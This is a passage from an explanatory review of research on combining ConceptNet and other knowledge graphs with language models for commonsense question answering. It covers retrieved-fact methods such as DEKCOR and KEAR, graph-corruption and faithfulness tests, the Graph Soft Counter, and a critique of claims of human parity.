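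Chang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by varying the number of SocialIQA training questions. With 5% of them, about 1,650, training on ATOMIC beforehand raised accuracy from 70.3% to 72.9%. The gain was 1.0 point with 10% of the questions, 3.0 with 20%, and 1.1 with all 33,000. These uneven results roughly support the reply. They are weaker support for ConceptNet, because Chang and colleagues did not repeat their ConceptNet training with fewer questions, and because SocialIQA was written from ATOMIC.

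Gurgurov, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Impact*, trained adapters for 30 languages with little text for pretraining, including Welsh, Yoruba and Tibetan. They compared training on sentences made from ConceptNet with training on up to a gigabyte of web text per language, using XLM-R and mBERT, multilingual relatives of RoBERTa and BERT. ConceptNet alone brought small gains at best. For languages missing from XLM-R's pretraining, it lowered the topic classification score from 34.5 to at most 33.6 out of 100, while web text raised it to 51.4.

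Combining ConceptNet with the web text worked better at one task, finding the names of people and places in text. In the same languages, XLM-R scored 54.5 without language adapters, 54.4 with the web text, 49.4 with ConceptNet and 61.8 with both. For mBERT, combining the two brought no further improvement. The comparison between the two resources is uneven because ConceptNet supplied only a few megabytes per language, so it shows which is more useful in practice but not which helps more per sentence.

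### Training on concepts in 2026

Recent work has returned to changing what a language model learns to predict, with a different idea of a concept. Ordinary training rewards only the exact next word in the text and treats a synonym as an error. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, reward any word that would express the same meaning. In a sentence about a sticker that can be "placed" somewhere, "put" and "attached" also count. The loss for that word is the negative logarithm of the group's total probability:

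L = −log Σ p(t)

If the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.3, "put" 0.2 and "attached" 0.1, the ordinary loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and the concept loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The concept loss therefore reduces the pressure on the model to lower the probability of "put".

The program builds these groups from the language model's own predictions, not from ConceptNet or any other graph. For each noun, verb or adjective, it takes the 100 words to which the model gives the highest probability in that position. It then keeps those whose vectors are close to the original word's, or has an instruction-tuned version of the model pick the synonyms. The labels are therefore a filtered form of the model's implicit knowledge, and they can't add facts that the model lacks.

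Zhang and colleagues trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 8,000 short passages. Averaged over OpenBookQA and two other sets of science questions, the concept-trained models beat every comparison, including models trained on random words in place of synonyms. On PIQA, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which tests predicting what happens next in a scene, they did no better than models with the same amount of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that science questions depend on word meanings, while common sense depends on expectations about physical situations that synonyms don't capture. Lauscher and colleagues had similarly found that training on ConceptNet itself improved world knowledge but not what the test called common sense.

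*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) classes this method as one that draws concepts from the model, and lists few training objectives that take them from outside sources such as graphs. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) moves slightly towards an outside source by building a fixed list of 9,061 concepts. Two language models and WordNet propose synonyms for each word, and a third language model decides which fit the sentence. Across nine models, training on these concepts beat ordinary training and the other baselines in 26 of 27 comparisons on knowledge and sentiment. On commonsense questions, it again made little difference.

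## Adding retrieved facts to the question text (2020 to 2022)

The simplest way to give a language model a fact is to add it to the question as text. For Anna's milk, a program looks up (milk, AtLocation, fridge), writes "milk is located in fridge", and combines this sentence with the question and the option "fridge". The model needs no new parts because its attention covers the added fact like any other sentence. The program prepares one such text for each option. After fine-tuning on questions in this format, the model scores each text, and the option with the highest score becomes its answer.

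Adding retrieved facts to the question keeps them in a form people can read and correct, unlike extra training on triples, and it works with almost any language model. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text, and irrelevant facts can make its answers worse, so the results depend heavily on which triples the program retrieves.

### Triples as sentences

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Enhanced Commonsense Question Answering via Knowledge-to-Text Transformation*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2021) took all paths of up to two edges between the concepts in the question and those in each answer option. They wrote a template for each relation, such as "X is a Y" for IsA, and used it to turn every edge into a sentence. They also tried rewording these sentences with a paraphrasing program, and replacing them with the best-matching sentence from Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA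 for four language models, including XLNet and ALBERT, two 2019 successors to BERT.

| Text added to the question | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.6% | 68.9% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| template sentences | 67.9% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| paraphrases | 67.2% | 74.9% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| all three | 70.4% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 83.3% |

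The template sentences are often clumsy ("hike in order to walk"), yet they did better than fluent paraphrases or real sentences, perhaps because their regular form is easy for a model to learn. With all three kinds of text, RoBERTa matched the best RoBERTa system that used a graph network, and XLNet beat its graph-based counterpart by one point. Longer paths lowered the score. With paths of up to three edges, XLNet got 68.6%, slightly less than with no facts.

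Gains were mostly smaller on benchmarks that were not based on ConceptNet. Adding template sentences raised RoBERTa's score by 0.5 points on HellaSwag, 0.7 on SocialIQA and 1.1 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, compared with 1.9 on CommonsenseQA, which was based on ConceptNet.

Bian and colleagues argue that a graph could help much more if programs picked better facts. When they replaced the retrieved facts with explanations people wrote for each question, XLNet reached 85.1%. But these explanations come close to stating the answer. For a question about how family members like to greet each other, the explanation is "people who are family like to hug", and the right option is "hug". So the 85.1% overstates what perfect retrieval from a graph could achieve.

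Their study of 50 wrong answers is more useful. In 15 cases, irrelevant facts misled the model, and in 13 the program found nothing relevant. In 21, the facts supported a wrong option as well as the right one. For example, one question asks what airplanes do as they arrive at the gate, and the program supplied both "airplanes can slow down" and "airplanes can speed up". Both are true, but the triples don't include when airplanes do each.

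### DEKCOR: one triple and two definitions

A Microsoft team limited the noise by adding only one triple per option. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*, call their system DEKCOR. It starts from the question concept and the option's concept, both of which CommonsenseQA supplies. If ConceptNet has an edge between them, DEKCOR uses that triple. If not, it scores every triple j that contains the option's concept and takes the best one:

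sⱼ = wⱼ × N / Nᵣ

Here wⱼ is the triple's edge weight in ConceptNet, N is the number of triples found for the option's concept, and Nᵣ is the number of those that share triple j's relation. The formula therefore favours well-supported facts and facts whose relation is rare among those triples.

Suppose the program finds ten triples for "salad", eight with AtLocation and two with HasProperty. The best-supported location has a weight of 4.0 and the best-supported property a weight of 2.0. The location scores 4.0 × 10/8 = 5, and the property scores 2.0 × 10/2 = 10. The program adds the property, although its weight is half the location's.

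The extra weight given to rare relations can easily outweigh the support for a fact. Among ten triples, a relation that occurs once multiplies its triple's weight by 10, whereas fifteen contributions raised the weight of the edge from milk to the fridge only to 6.63. The formula also doesn't depend on the question, so if there is no direct edge, the program adds the same fact about salad whether the question is about dogs or picnics. To avoid vague facts, DEKCOR uses only ten relations, including AtLocation, Causes and Desires, and leaves out RelatedTo.

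A triple doesn't define its concepts, so DEKCOR also adds a Wiktionary definition of each. It looks up the concept as written, then its root form, then its last word. For example, it finds no entry for "taking notes", so it uses the one for "take notes". It always uses the first definition listed, which may be for the wrong sense of the word.

For a question about where to find magazines, the finished text for the option "bookstore" contains, in this order:

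1. the question and the option
2. "magazines" and its definition, a non-academic periodical publication
3. "bookstore" and its definition, a store where books are bought and sold
4. the triple (magazines, AtLocation, bookstore)

ALBERT produces a vector for each token in this text. A small added layer turns a weighted average of these vectors into the option's score.

The team measured what each kind of text contributed on the development questions:

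| Text added to the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| triple | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| definitions | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| triple and definitions | 84.7% | 82.2% |

The triple added 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA, the benchmark written from ConceptNet, and nothing on OpenBookQA. One likely reason is that ConceptNet usually has no edge between the question concept and the invented option in CommonsenseQA. DEKCOR's triple for that option therefore usually doesn't mention the question concept, which can help the model rule the option out. Another possible reason is that OpenBookQA doesn't name its concepts, so DEKCOR has to infer them from how often they occur in science facts retrieved for the question, and it may pick the wrong ones.

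Definitions helped a little on both benchmarks. One question asks which option is not a quirk of bats. The model chose "eating bugs" without a definition, but correctly chose "laying eggs" when given one that describes bats as insectivorous. Definitions added 1.8 points on OpenBookQA, which is only nine questions out of 500.

A single DEKCOR model scored 80.7% on the official CommonsenseQA test. KCR, an earlier ALBERT system whose rule for choosing triples DEKCOR adopted, had scored 79.5%.

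### KEAR: adding solved questions

Much of the same team then built KEAR, described in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*. Xu and colleagues kept the triple and the definitions and added similar questions from the training data, together with their right answers. For each option, KEAR retrieves the ten training questions that best match the question, the option, and their triple and definitions. It ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The training questions come either from CommonsenseQA alone or from a pool of up to 17 datasets.

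The team calls this "external attention", as opposed to the self-attention within a text. In practice, KEAR joins the facts to the question, marks which part is which, and runs the model's ordinary attention over all of it, with no separate attention mechanism.

The table shows development-set accuracy for three language models. ELECTRA-large and DeBERTaV3-large were pretrained to detect words that another network had swapped into a text. DeBERTa-xxlarge is an older, larger model from the same family as DeBERTaV3-large.

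| Text added to the question | ELECTRA-large | DeBERTa-xxlarge | DeBERTaV3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| ConceptNet triple | 85.2% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| definitions | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| solved questions | 84.0% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| all three | 88.7% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

ConceptNet added 3.1 points for ELECTRA-large, 2.6 for DeBERTa-xxlarge and 2.1 for DeBERTaV3-large, so models that scored higher without the graph gained less from it. The 2.1-point gain amounts to 26 of 1,221 questions, and each score is the best of three runs, which makes small differences less certain. For DeBERTaV3-large, adding definitions gained 0.5 points and adding solved questions gained 2.5. Combining both with ConceptNet gained 6.6 points, more than the sum of the separate gains.

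The missing edge could account for all of the graph's gain. On the same assumption as for BERT-large, ruling out the invented option alone would raise DeBERTaV3-large from 84.6% to about 88%, a larger gain than the triples gave. *Azure AI milestone*, Microsoft's announcement of the result, even mentions this clue when describing the question about a treat for a dog, noting in brackets that "salad" does not appear among the facts from the graph.

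Solved questions can also nearly reveal the answer. For the same question about a treat, KEAR retrieved the training question "What do dogs like to eat?" with the answer "bones". The dictionary definition of a bone, a composite material in the skeletons of vertebrates, doesn't mention dogs or treats.

Another paper by an overlapping team, *Training Data is More Valuable than You Think* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), tested solved questions on their own. Its method, REINA, raised the CommonsenseQA development score of a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion weights from 84.0% to 88.8%. When the search also compared triples and definitions, as KEAR's does, the score was only 86.8%, so ConceptNet and the dictionary made the search worse.

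The gain did not carry over to aNLI or PIQA when REINA searched without outside knowledge. It scored 88.6% on aNLI, against 88.8% for plain DeBERTa, and 85.5% on PIQA, against 85.6%. With outside knowledge, its scores rose to 89.6% and 86.9%.

A possible explanation is that the random split breaks up CommonsenseQA's sets of three questions, so many test questions come from the same set as a training question. The training question's right answer is a wrong option for the test question, and a model trained on it could learn to avoid that option. Wang and colleagues did not test for this effect.

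### Compared with a better language model

All these gains are smaller than the gain from choosing a better language model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on CommonsenseQA with no added text, and took the score for T5-11B from another study:

| Model | Weights | Development set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 175 billion | 73.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | 110 million | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 76.7% |
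| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 81.2% |
| ELECTRA-large | 335 million | 81.3% |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 83.5% |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 1.5 billion | 83.8% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 418 million | 84.6% |

Moving from RoBERTa-large to DeBERTaV3-large adds 7.9 points. That is nearly four times what ConceptNet then adds to DeBERTaV3-large, and more than the 6.6 points from the triple, the definitions and the solved questions combined. Little of this gain can come from size, because DeBERTaV3-large has only 18% more weights. It came mainly from better design and pretraining, which don't require hand-written facts. In 2021, replacing RoBERTa would have improved a system built on it more than adding ConceptNet.

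A system can combine a stronger language model with a graph, and the graph still improved the best model available. But comparing a new system that has a graph with an old one that doesn't can make gains from the language model look like gains from the graph. For example, KEAR scored 6.1 points higher than DEKCOR on the leaderboard, partly because it replaced ALBERT with ELECTRA and DeBERTa.

### The claim of human parity

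KEAR scored 89.4% on the official CommonsenseQA test, compared with 88.9% for humans. The paper calls this human parity, and Microsoft's announcement used the stronger phrase "surpasses human performance".

KEAR's 89.4% came from 39 models voting on each question. The team trained 48 models, ranked them by their score on the development set, and kept the top 39 because that number gave the best combined vote on that set. A single KEAR model scored 86.1% on the test set, 2.8 points below the human score.

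KEAR's score of 89.4% is higher than the human score of 88.9% by about six questions out of 1,140. KEAR's margin of error is about ±1.8 points, and the human score is far less certain because it comes from a vote of five workers on 100 questions, so these scores do not establish whether KEAR is more accurate than people.

Comparing a vote among models with a vote among people is fairer than comparing it with one person's answers, but 39 models still have an advantage over five people. The single model's 86.1% does not show that KEAR is worse than a typical person, because a typical person's score cannot be determined from the human vote.

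Other benchmarks have the same problem. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. For six of the SuperGLUE tests, the human score was a majority vote of five workers on 100 questions, as for CommonsenseQA, while the systems answered the full test sets. They found no real evidence that language models were better than people at these tests, or that they were worse.

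They also point out that a system can learn accidental patterns in a dataset that people cannot see. The missing edge is one such pattern, because KEAR could look up which options ConceptNet linked to the question, while the five workers had only the question and its options.

### The argument for smaller models

Xu and colleagues present KEAR as an alternative to ever-larger models. They argue that a moderate-sized model is enough if it can look facts up, because it doesn't need to store them all in its weights. Smaller models cost less to run and pollute less, and more researchers can use them. They mainly compare KEAR with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and scored 73.0% after fine-tuning. KEAR reached 89.4% with models of at most 1.5 billion weights.

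The best evidence for this view is that DeBERTaV3-large, with retrieved text, scored 91.2% on the development set, 7.7 points more than T5-11B, a model 26 times its size. Retrieving the text also takes little computation, because it requires only word matching and a search.

The comparison with GPT-3 is much weaker evidence. Even without retrieved text, every other model the team compared beat GPT-3, including ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million weights. GPT-3 also had the lowest score on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3's result shows that size alone did not guarantee a good score on this kind of test, but not that a graph can replace size.

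The figure of 1.5 billion weights is also misleading because it covers only the largest model. The 39 models in the vote have about 29 billion weights in total, more than two and a half times as many as T5-11B. Without the vote, KEAR's test score is 86.1%.

Retrieved text helps much less on ordinary language tasks. In *Does Knowledge Help General NLU?* (2021), Xu, Fang and colleagues, three of them from the DEKCOR team, added dictionary definitions or vectors from Wikidata to eight language models and tested them on ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or grammar. The average gain was about 0.46 points. Simply adding definitions to the end of the text lowered RoBERTa-large's average on eight of the tasks from 89.37 to 89.31, and the smaller RoBERTa-base's from 85.34 to 84.69. Modifying the attention so that only the word being defined could draw on its definition raised the two averages to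 89.77 and 85.75. Irrelevant text evidently hurts performance on these tasks unless something limits its influence.

The KEAR team also makes an argument unrelated to accuracy, that keeping the facts outside the model lets people change the system's behaviour by adding or deleting an entry in the graph. This works only if the model bases its answers on the content of the retrieved facts. The team supports that assumption with two worked examples but does not test whether changing a fact changes the answer.

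## Tests of whether the models use the graph's content (2020 to 2023)

A higher score with ConceptNet attached does not prove that its facts produced the gain. The extra network could be using an answer option's lack of an edge as a clue, or it could be improving training. To test this, researchers changed the facts and measured the score again. If a model bases its answers on facts such as (milk, AtLocation, fridge), replacing them with nonsense should remove the gain.

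Corrupting the graph after training shows what the finished model depends on, while training a model on wrong facts from the start shows whether true facts were necessary for the gain.

### Corrupting every edge

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two systems with the original ConceptNet, froze all the weights, changed every edge in the graph and tested the systems again. The systems were MHGRN, which sends messages along whole paths, and a relation network (RN), which turns each path into a vector and takes a weighted average of the vectors. Both used BERT-base as their language model.

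They tried four simple corruptions, illustrated here with the fact (milk, AtLocation, fridge):

- Relation swapping picks two edges at random and exchanges their relations. Swapping with a UsedFor edge would give (milk, UsedFor, fridge).
- Relation replacement gives the edge the relation that a scoring model, trained on the original graph, rates as least plausible. The result might be (milk, Causes, fridge).
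- Edge rewiring keeps "milk" and AtLocation but attaches them to a concept that was not a neighbour of "milk", such as "violin".
- Edge deletion removes edges until only ten are left in the whole graph.

A fifth corruption, like relation replacement, changes only the relation names, but a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) picks each new name from the least plausible candidates. The reward rises as the frozen model's answers get closer to the right ones, so the program searches for a graph that makes little sense to a person but keeps the model's score high.

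The table shows MHGRN's accuracy. The last row comes from a separate check, in which the graph network's output was a vector of zeros.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| none (BERT-base alone) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| original ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| relations swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| relations replaced | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| edges rewired | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| all but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
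| relations replaced by the learned program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| output set to zeros | 54.0% | 66.4% |

On OpenBookQA, with only ten edges left, almost every subgraph is a set of unconnected concepts, yet MHGRN lost only two questions out of 500 and RN lost none. Even with zeros in place of the graph network's output, MHGRN kept 4.4 points of its 6-point gain. Most of the gain therefore cannot have come from facts retrieved during the test. Training alongside a graph network may have left BERT with better weights, or BERT alone may have scored low by chance, which happens easily on such a small test.

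On CommonsenseQA, the models depended on the graph, since every simple corruption lowered the score to BERT's level or below. Deleting edges also removes the clue that a missing edge gives, because no option then has an edge. But swapping relations kept all the connections in place and still removed the gain, so MHGRN must have learned something from the relation names. When relations were replaced, the score fell to the no-graph level once 60% of the edges had new names.

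The learned corruption kept 2.1 of the 3.8 points that ConceptNet had added. The scoring model rated the corrupted graph's edges at an average plausibility of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.94 for the original graph. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the graph as people do, since a person could not use a fact like (milk, Causes, fridge).

The models still respond to the graph's content, since arbitrary corruptions worked less well than the learned ones. The program was rewarded for right answers, so it may have turned the relation names into a code that the network can use and people can't read. Raman and colleagues accept that their corrupted graphs contain useful information, and they see a practical benefit in models that tolerate errors in a graph.

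They ran the same test on systems that recommend films and music, where the relation names hardly mattered. On a film dataset, one system scored 96.62 out of 100 both with the original graph and with all relations swapped. Rewiring every edge lowered its score only to 96.24, so which items were linked hardly mattered either. Deleting nearly all edges lowered it to 90.36, below the 91.30 it reached without a graph, so the system did need edges of some kind. Rewiring lowered another system's score more, from 97.46 to 93.42.

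### Do the paths explain the answers?

Raman and colleagues also had people judge the paths that supposedly explain MHGRN's answers. From each benchmark, they took 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and found the path with the most attention for each answer option. Three people rated each path from 0 to 1 on readability (whether it made sense) and usability (whether it was relevant to the question and the option).

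| Graph | Readability, CommonsenseQA | Usability, CommonsenseQA | Readability, OpenBookQA | Usability, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| learned corruption | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

One question was about a man who chose not to print his cards because he wanted them to be more personal. The raters found the original graph's path (print, Antonym, handwritten) sensible, but not the corrupted graph's path (print, NotDesires, handwritten). They rated most paths from the original graph as hardly relevant, even though the model had answered every one of these questions correctly.

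The ratings are weak evidence, though. The raters agreed only slightly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement). They also rated the paths for wrong options, and nobody would expect a path from "print" to a wrong answer to look relevant.

A path can also convince people even if the model did not use it. Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, call an explanation plausible if it is convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the facts the model used. Since the final network in MHGRN and QA-GNN also receives the text vector, a path through the graph can never fully explain an answer.

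To measure how much the graph contributes, they shuffled the subgraphs so that each question was paired with another question's subgraph. They trained ten versions of each system in every condition, using RoBERTa-large. They then repeated the experiment with two changes that force a system to rely on its graph: removing the text vector from the final step, and also freezing RoBERTa so that it could not learn the task.

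| System | CommonsenseQA, own subgraph | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, own subgraph | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.3% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| QA-GNN, no text vector | 64.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| QA-GNN, no text vector, RoBERTa frozen | 30.5% | 19.5% | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| MHGRN | 69.7% | 69.1% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| MHGRN, no text vector | 24.7% | 19.6% | 42.6% | 32.0% |
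| MHGRN, no text vector, RoBERTa frozen | 24.5% | 19.8% | 41.0% | 36.0% |

Shuffling made no significant difference to the unmodified systems on either benchmark. If a model does just as well with a graph about something else, an explanation drawn from the graph cannot be faithful. But the QA-GNN versions in this experiment scored about three points lower than Yasunaga and colleagues had reported, and only about 1.6 points higher than RoBERTa alone, so there was little gain for shuffling to remove.

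With RoBERTa frozen, the modified QA-GNN scored 30.5% on CommonsenseQA with the right subgraphs and 19.5% with shuffled ones, compared with 20% for guessing. The subgraphs therefore hold some information about the answers, but far too little to replace the language model. Aglionby and Teufel consider faithful explanations worth a loss of accuracy, which was 40 points here. A later paper, *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), still listed the problem as unsolved.

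### Graph Soft Counter

If the graph networks extract so little from a subgraph, a much simpler network should do as well. Wang and colleagues tested this in their edge-counting study, first identifying which parts of KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN were unnecessary.

"GNN is a Counter?" used a pruning method called sparse variational dropout, which treats each weight as a range of values around an average instead of a single number. Training balances accuracy against a penalty that shrinks as a weight gets noisier. If noise in a weight hurts the predictions, training keeps that weight precise. Otherwise, the noise grows until it is much larger than the average, and the program sets the weight to zero.

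The pruned systems were at least as accurate as the originals. On CommonsenseQA's in-house test, KagNet went from 69.0% to 70.5%, MHGRN from 71.1% to 72.7%, and QA-GNN from 73.4% to 73.6%. In all three, pruning removed nearly everything in the layers that process the concepts' initial vectors, so the systems hardly needed information about which concepts were in the graph. In QA-GNN it also removed the layer for relevance scores and most of the attention weights. Apart from the final layer, which computes the score, pruning removed the smallest share of the part that encodes the relation on each edge and the types of the two nodes it joins.

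Wang and colleagues then built a network from that part alone and called it Graph Soft Counter. Each node and each edge holds one number, where a QA-GNN node holds 200. As in QA-GNN, one node represents the question and is linked to all the concepts that the question and the option mention. Every edge runs in both directions. For each answer option, the program does the following:

1. A small network gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, its soft count. The network's only inputs are the relation and the types of the two nodes, such as "concept from the question".
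2. The program sets the value of every node to 0.
3. It adds to each edge's number the value of the node where that edge starts.
4. It gives each node a new value, the sum of the numbers on the edges that end there.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 once.
6. It takes the value of the question node as the graph score.
7. A single layer turns RoBERTa's vector for the question and option into a text score.
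8. The program adds the two scores.

The option with the highest total is the answer. On the graph side, only the network in step 1 has weights to learn, about 3,000 of them, and steps 2 to 6 are plain addition.

One example is a question about a treat that a dog will enjoy, with "dog" as the only question concept. In this example, each edge between the question node and a concept has an invented soft count of 0.1 in each direction. The edge (dog, Desires, bone) has an invented count of 0.3, and its reverse has 0.2, also invented.

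In the first round, all node values are 0, so step 3 changes nothing. "Dog" then receives 0.1 from the question node and 0.2 from "bone", for a total of 0.3. "Bone" receives 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4. In the second round, the edge from "dog" to the question node rises to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the edge from "bone" rises to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The question node adds these two values, so the graph score is 0.9.

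ConceptNet has no edge between "dog" and "salad", which leaves only the four edges of 0.1 and a score of 0.4. The other three options have the same relation to "dog" as "bone" does, so they also get 0.9. With invented text scores, the totals are:

| Option | Text score | Graph score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bone | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| salad | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| affection | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| lots of attention | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
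| petted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

RoBERTa alone would have chosen "salad". The graph score rules out that option because it is missing an edge, and RoBERTa's text scores then determine the choice among the remaining options.

The graph score of 0.9 is also the sum of the six soft counts (four times 0.1, plus 0.3 and 0.2). The score equals this sum for any subgraph that contains only concepts from the question and the option, which is the version that scored best. The first round adds up the soft counts of the edges that end at each concept. The second passes these sums to the question node and adds the soft counts of the edges that end there. Each edge therefore counts exactly once, and the two rounds amount to only a weighted count of edges.

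Wang and colleagues list the edges with the highest soft counts in the trained network and interpret them as the most important. The highest count, 0.96, belongs to a Desires edge between two concepts from the question. But such edges appear in the subgraphs of nearly all the options and add the same amount to each total, so they have almost no effect on the answer. Among the edges that join an option to the question, the highest count in the list is 0.31, for the relation "is".

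The table compares the counter with the larger graph networks. All of them use RoBERTa-large.

| System | Learned weights for the graph | CommonsenseQA, in-house test | OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA with science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no graph | 0 | 68.7% | 64.8% | 78.4% |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1% | 66.9% | 80.6% |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4% | 67.8% | 82.8% |
| plain edge count, one step | not given | 73.6% | not given | not given |
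| plain edge count, two steps | not given | 74.1% | not given | not given |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% | 86.7% |

The plain edge count, an even simpler method, counts how often each combination of relation and node types occurs in an option's subgraph, and a small network turns the counts into a score. This method matched QA-GNN. Retrieving more concepts did not help Graph Soft Counter either, which scored 74.5% with only the concepts mentioned in the question and option, and 73.9% with up to 256 concepts.

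On CommonsenseQA, the counter's lead over QA-GNN is about as large as the spread between runs. Two runs of the counter itself were both right on only 69% of the questions, so chance decides a fair number of answers. The counter's score equals the estimated score of a RoBERTa-large that only rules out the option without an edge. On OpenBookQA with science facts, the counter beat QA-GNN by 3.9 points and also beat the 84.8% that Zhang and colleagues later reached with GreaseLM.

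Defenders of the graph can argue that counting edges still uses its content. Volunteers contributed edges such as "dogs desire bones", so the number of edges between a question and an answer option measures how closely ConceptNet's contributors associated the two. The missing edge can't explain the counter's 8.3-point gain on OpenBookQA, whose questions don't come from ConceptNet, so the association itself may have helped. But Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with a corrupted graph. MHGRN did well on OpenBookQA with ten edges, so part of the counter's gain may also come from a better training run.

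Even if the edges supplied the whole gain, the result undermines the claim that these systems reason over the graph. The counter can't distinguish (dog, Desires, bone) from (dog, Desires, affection) or follow a chain of facts to a conclusion, so a system that could do either should have beaten it.

Other evidence suggests that the graph's content adds a few points on CommonsenseQA. In the ablations of *Dynamic Relevance Graph Network for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (2022), a system scored 69.6% without a subgraph, 72.6% with one, and 73.7% when it also received the relation names. The relation names added about one point, much as they had in QA-GNN.

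An average can also hide questions on which the graph helps a lot and others on which it does harm. In *SalKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the probabilities that a model gave each option with and without the graph, and labelled the graph useful wherever it moved the probability in the right direction by more than a set amount. They then trained models to predict these labels and rely on the graph accordingly, which raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by up to 2.76 points. Knowing when to ignore the graph thus improved accuracy more than the relation names did. But these labels show only that the graph helped, not whether the model understood a fact or picked up a clue such as the missing edge.

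### Random facts and noise

Besides giving models a graph alongside a question, researchers have fed facts into language models during fine-tuning, usually for tasks such as finding names in text. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested five such systems on 12 datasets to check whether it matters which facts the models receive. The facts came from Wikidata, WordNet, and Chinese and medical graphs, so the results are only indirect evidence about ConceptNet.

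A system that adds a knowledge graph to a language model normally finds the names in a sentence, looks them up in the graph and adds the matching facts. ERNIE adds a vector for each name to BERT's vectors, while K-BERT inserts whole triples into the sentence. Fu and colleagues trained and tested each system with matching facts, with facts drawn at random from the same graph, and with random numbers in place of facts.

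The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of correct answers a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct, on a scale up to 100. In Open Entity, a system identifies the type of a thing named in a sentence; in MedicalNER, it finds medical terms in patient records; in SQuAD, it answers questions about a passage; and in FewRel, it identifies the relation between two named things.

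| System and test | No added facts | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| K-BERT, MedicalNER | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| LUKE, SQuAD | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | not given |

In the first three rows, adding matching facts, random facts or random numbers all beat the model without added facts. Matching facts did no better than random ones, and random numbers did almost as well. A researcher who compared only the first two columns would have credited the facts with a gain of one or two points. For LUKE, even that comparison is doubtful, because the first column shows BERT-large and LUKE was built on the stronger RoBERTa.

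Fu and colleagues also gave a trained ERNIE random facts instead of matching ones. The vector ERNIE uses for its final decision stayed more than 98% similar throughout the network. On TACRED, another test about relations, over 99.6% of predictions stayed the same.

FewRel is the exception. Matching facts scored 2.25 points higher than random ones there, several times the spread between runs. Fu and colleagues distrust this result because the facts may reveal the answer. The task in FewRel is to identify the relation between two things, and ERNIE's vectors come from a method that represents a relation as the difference between the vectors of two things.

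Fu and colleagues suggest that the gains come from data augmentation, which means varying the training examples so that a model can't memorise them. An irrelevant fact or a random vector makes each example slightly different, which would explain why the content doesn't matter. To support this, they measured the gap between a model's error on its training examples and on new ones, which grows as the model memorises. Matching facts, random facts and noise all narrowed the gap. They call the idea "perhaps wild" and only one of many possibilities, and they did not compare the facts with ordinary data augmentation.

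They also suggest that the models get more knowledge than they can use. When they added more triples for each name, the difference between matching and random facts mostly shrank. They propose adding less knowledge and choosing more general facts. For a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the usual method adds a triple from Wikidata, which has more than 80 million entries. The revised method adds the name "Grumpy Cat", its type "cat" and the broader concept "animal" from WordNet, which has 117,000 concepts.

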